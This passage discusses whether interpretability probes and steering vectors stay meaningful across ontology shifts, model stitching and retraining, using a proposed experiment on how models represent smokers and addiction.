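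An ontology shift replaces the kinds of things a model describes, while fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it has already learned about people, smoking and regret from an enormous amount of text. Early pretraining is a better test, since a model at 0.22% of its training knows far less than the finished one. But even there, Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract a trait only once the model could write coherently about it.

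Moving a probe between different networks is another demanding test. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fits a linear map between models of different sizes to transfer probes and steering vectors. Vectors that make a model reply in a particular language transferred well for some languages and badly for others. But both models were trained on human text, so neither was likely to represent people with concepts that humans lack.

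Researchers could get closer by controlling a model's training text. They could train a model on text that explains smoking only through willpower and weakness of character, then identify its internal direction for a smoker who lacks willpower. After training it further on modern writing about addiction, they could check whether that direction now represented addiction, low mood or nothing clear. People could judge the result because they already know both ways of describing a smoker. They wouldn't have that advantage if an AI replaced "wanting to quit" with concepts nobody had thought of yet.
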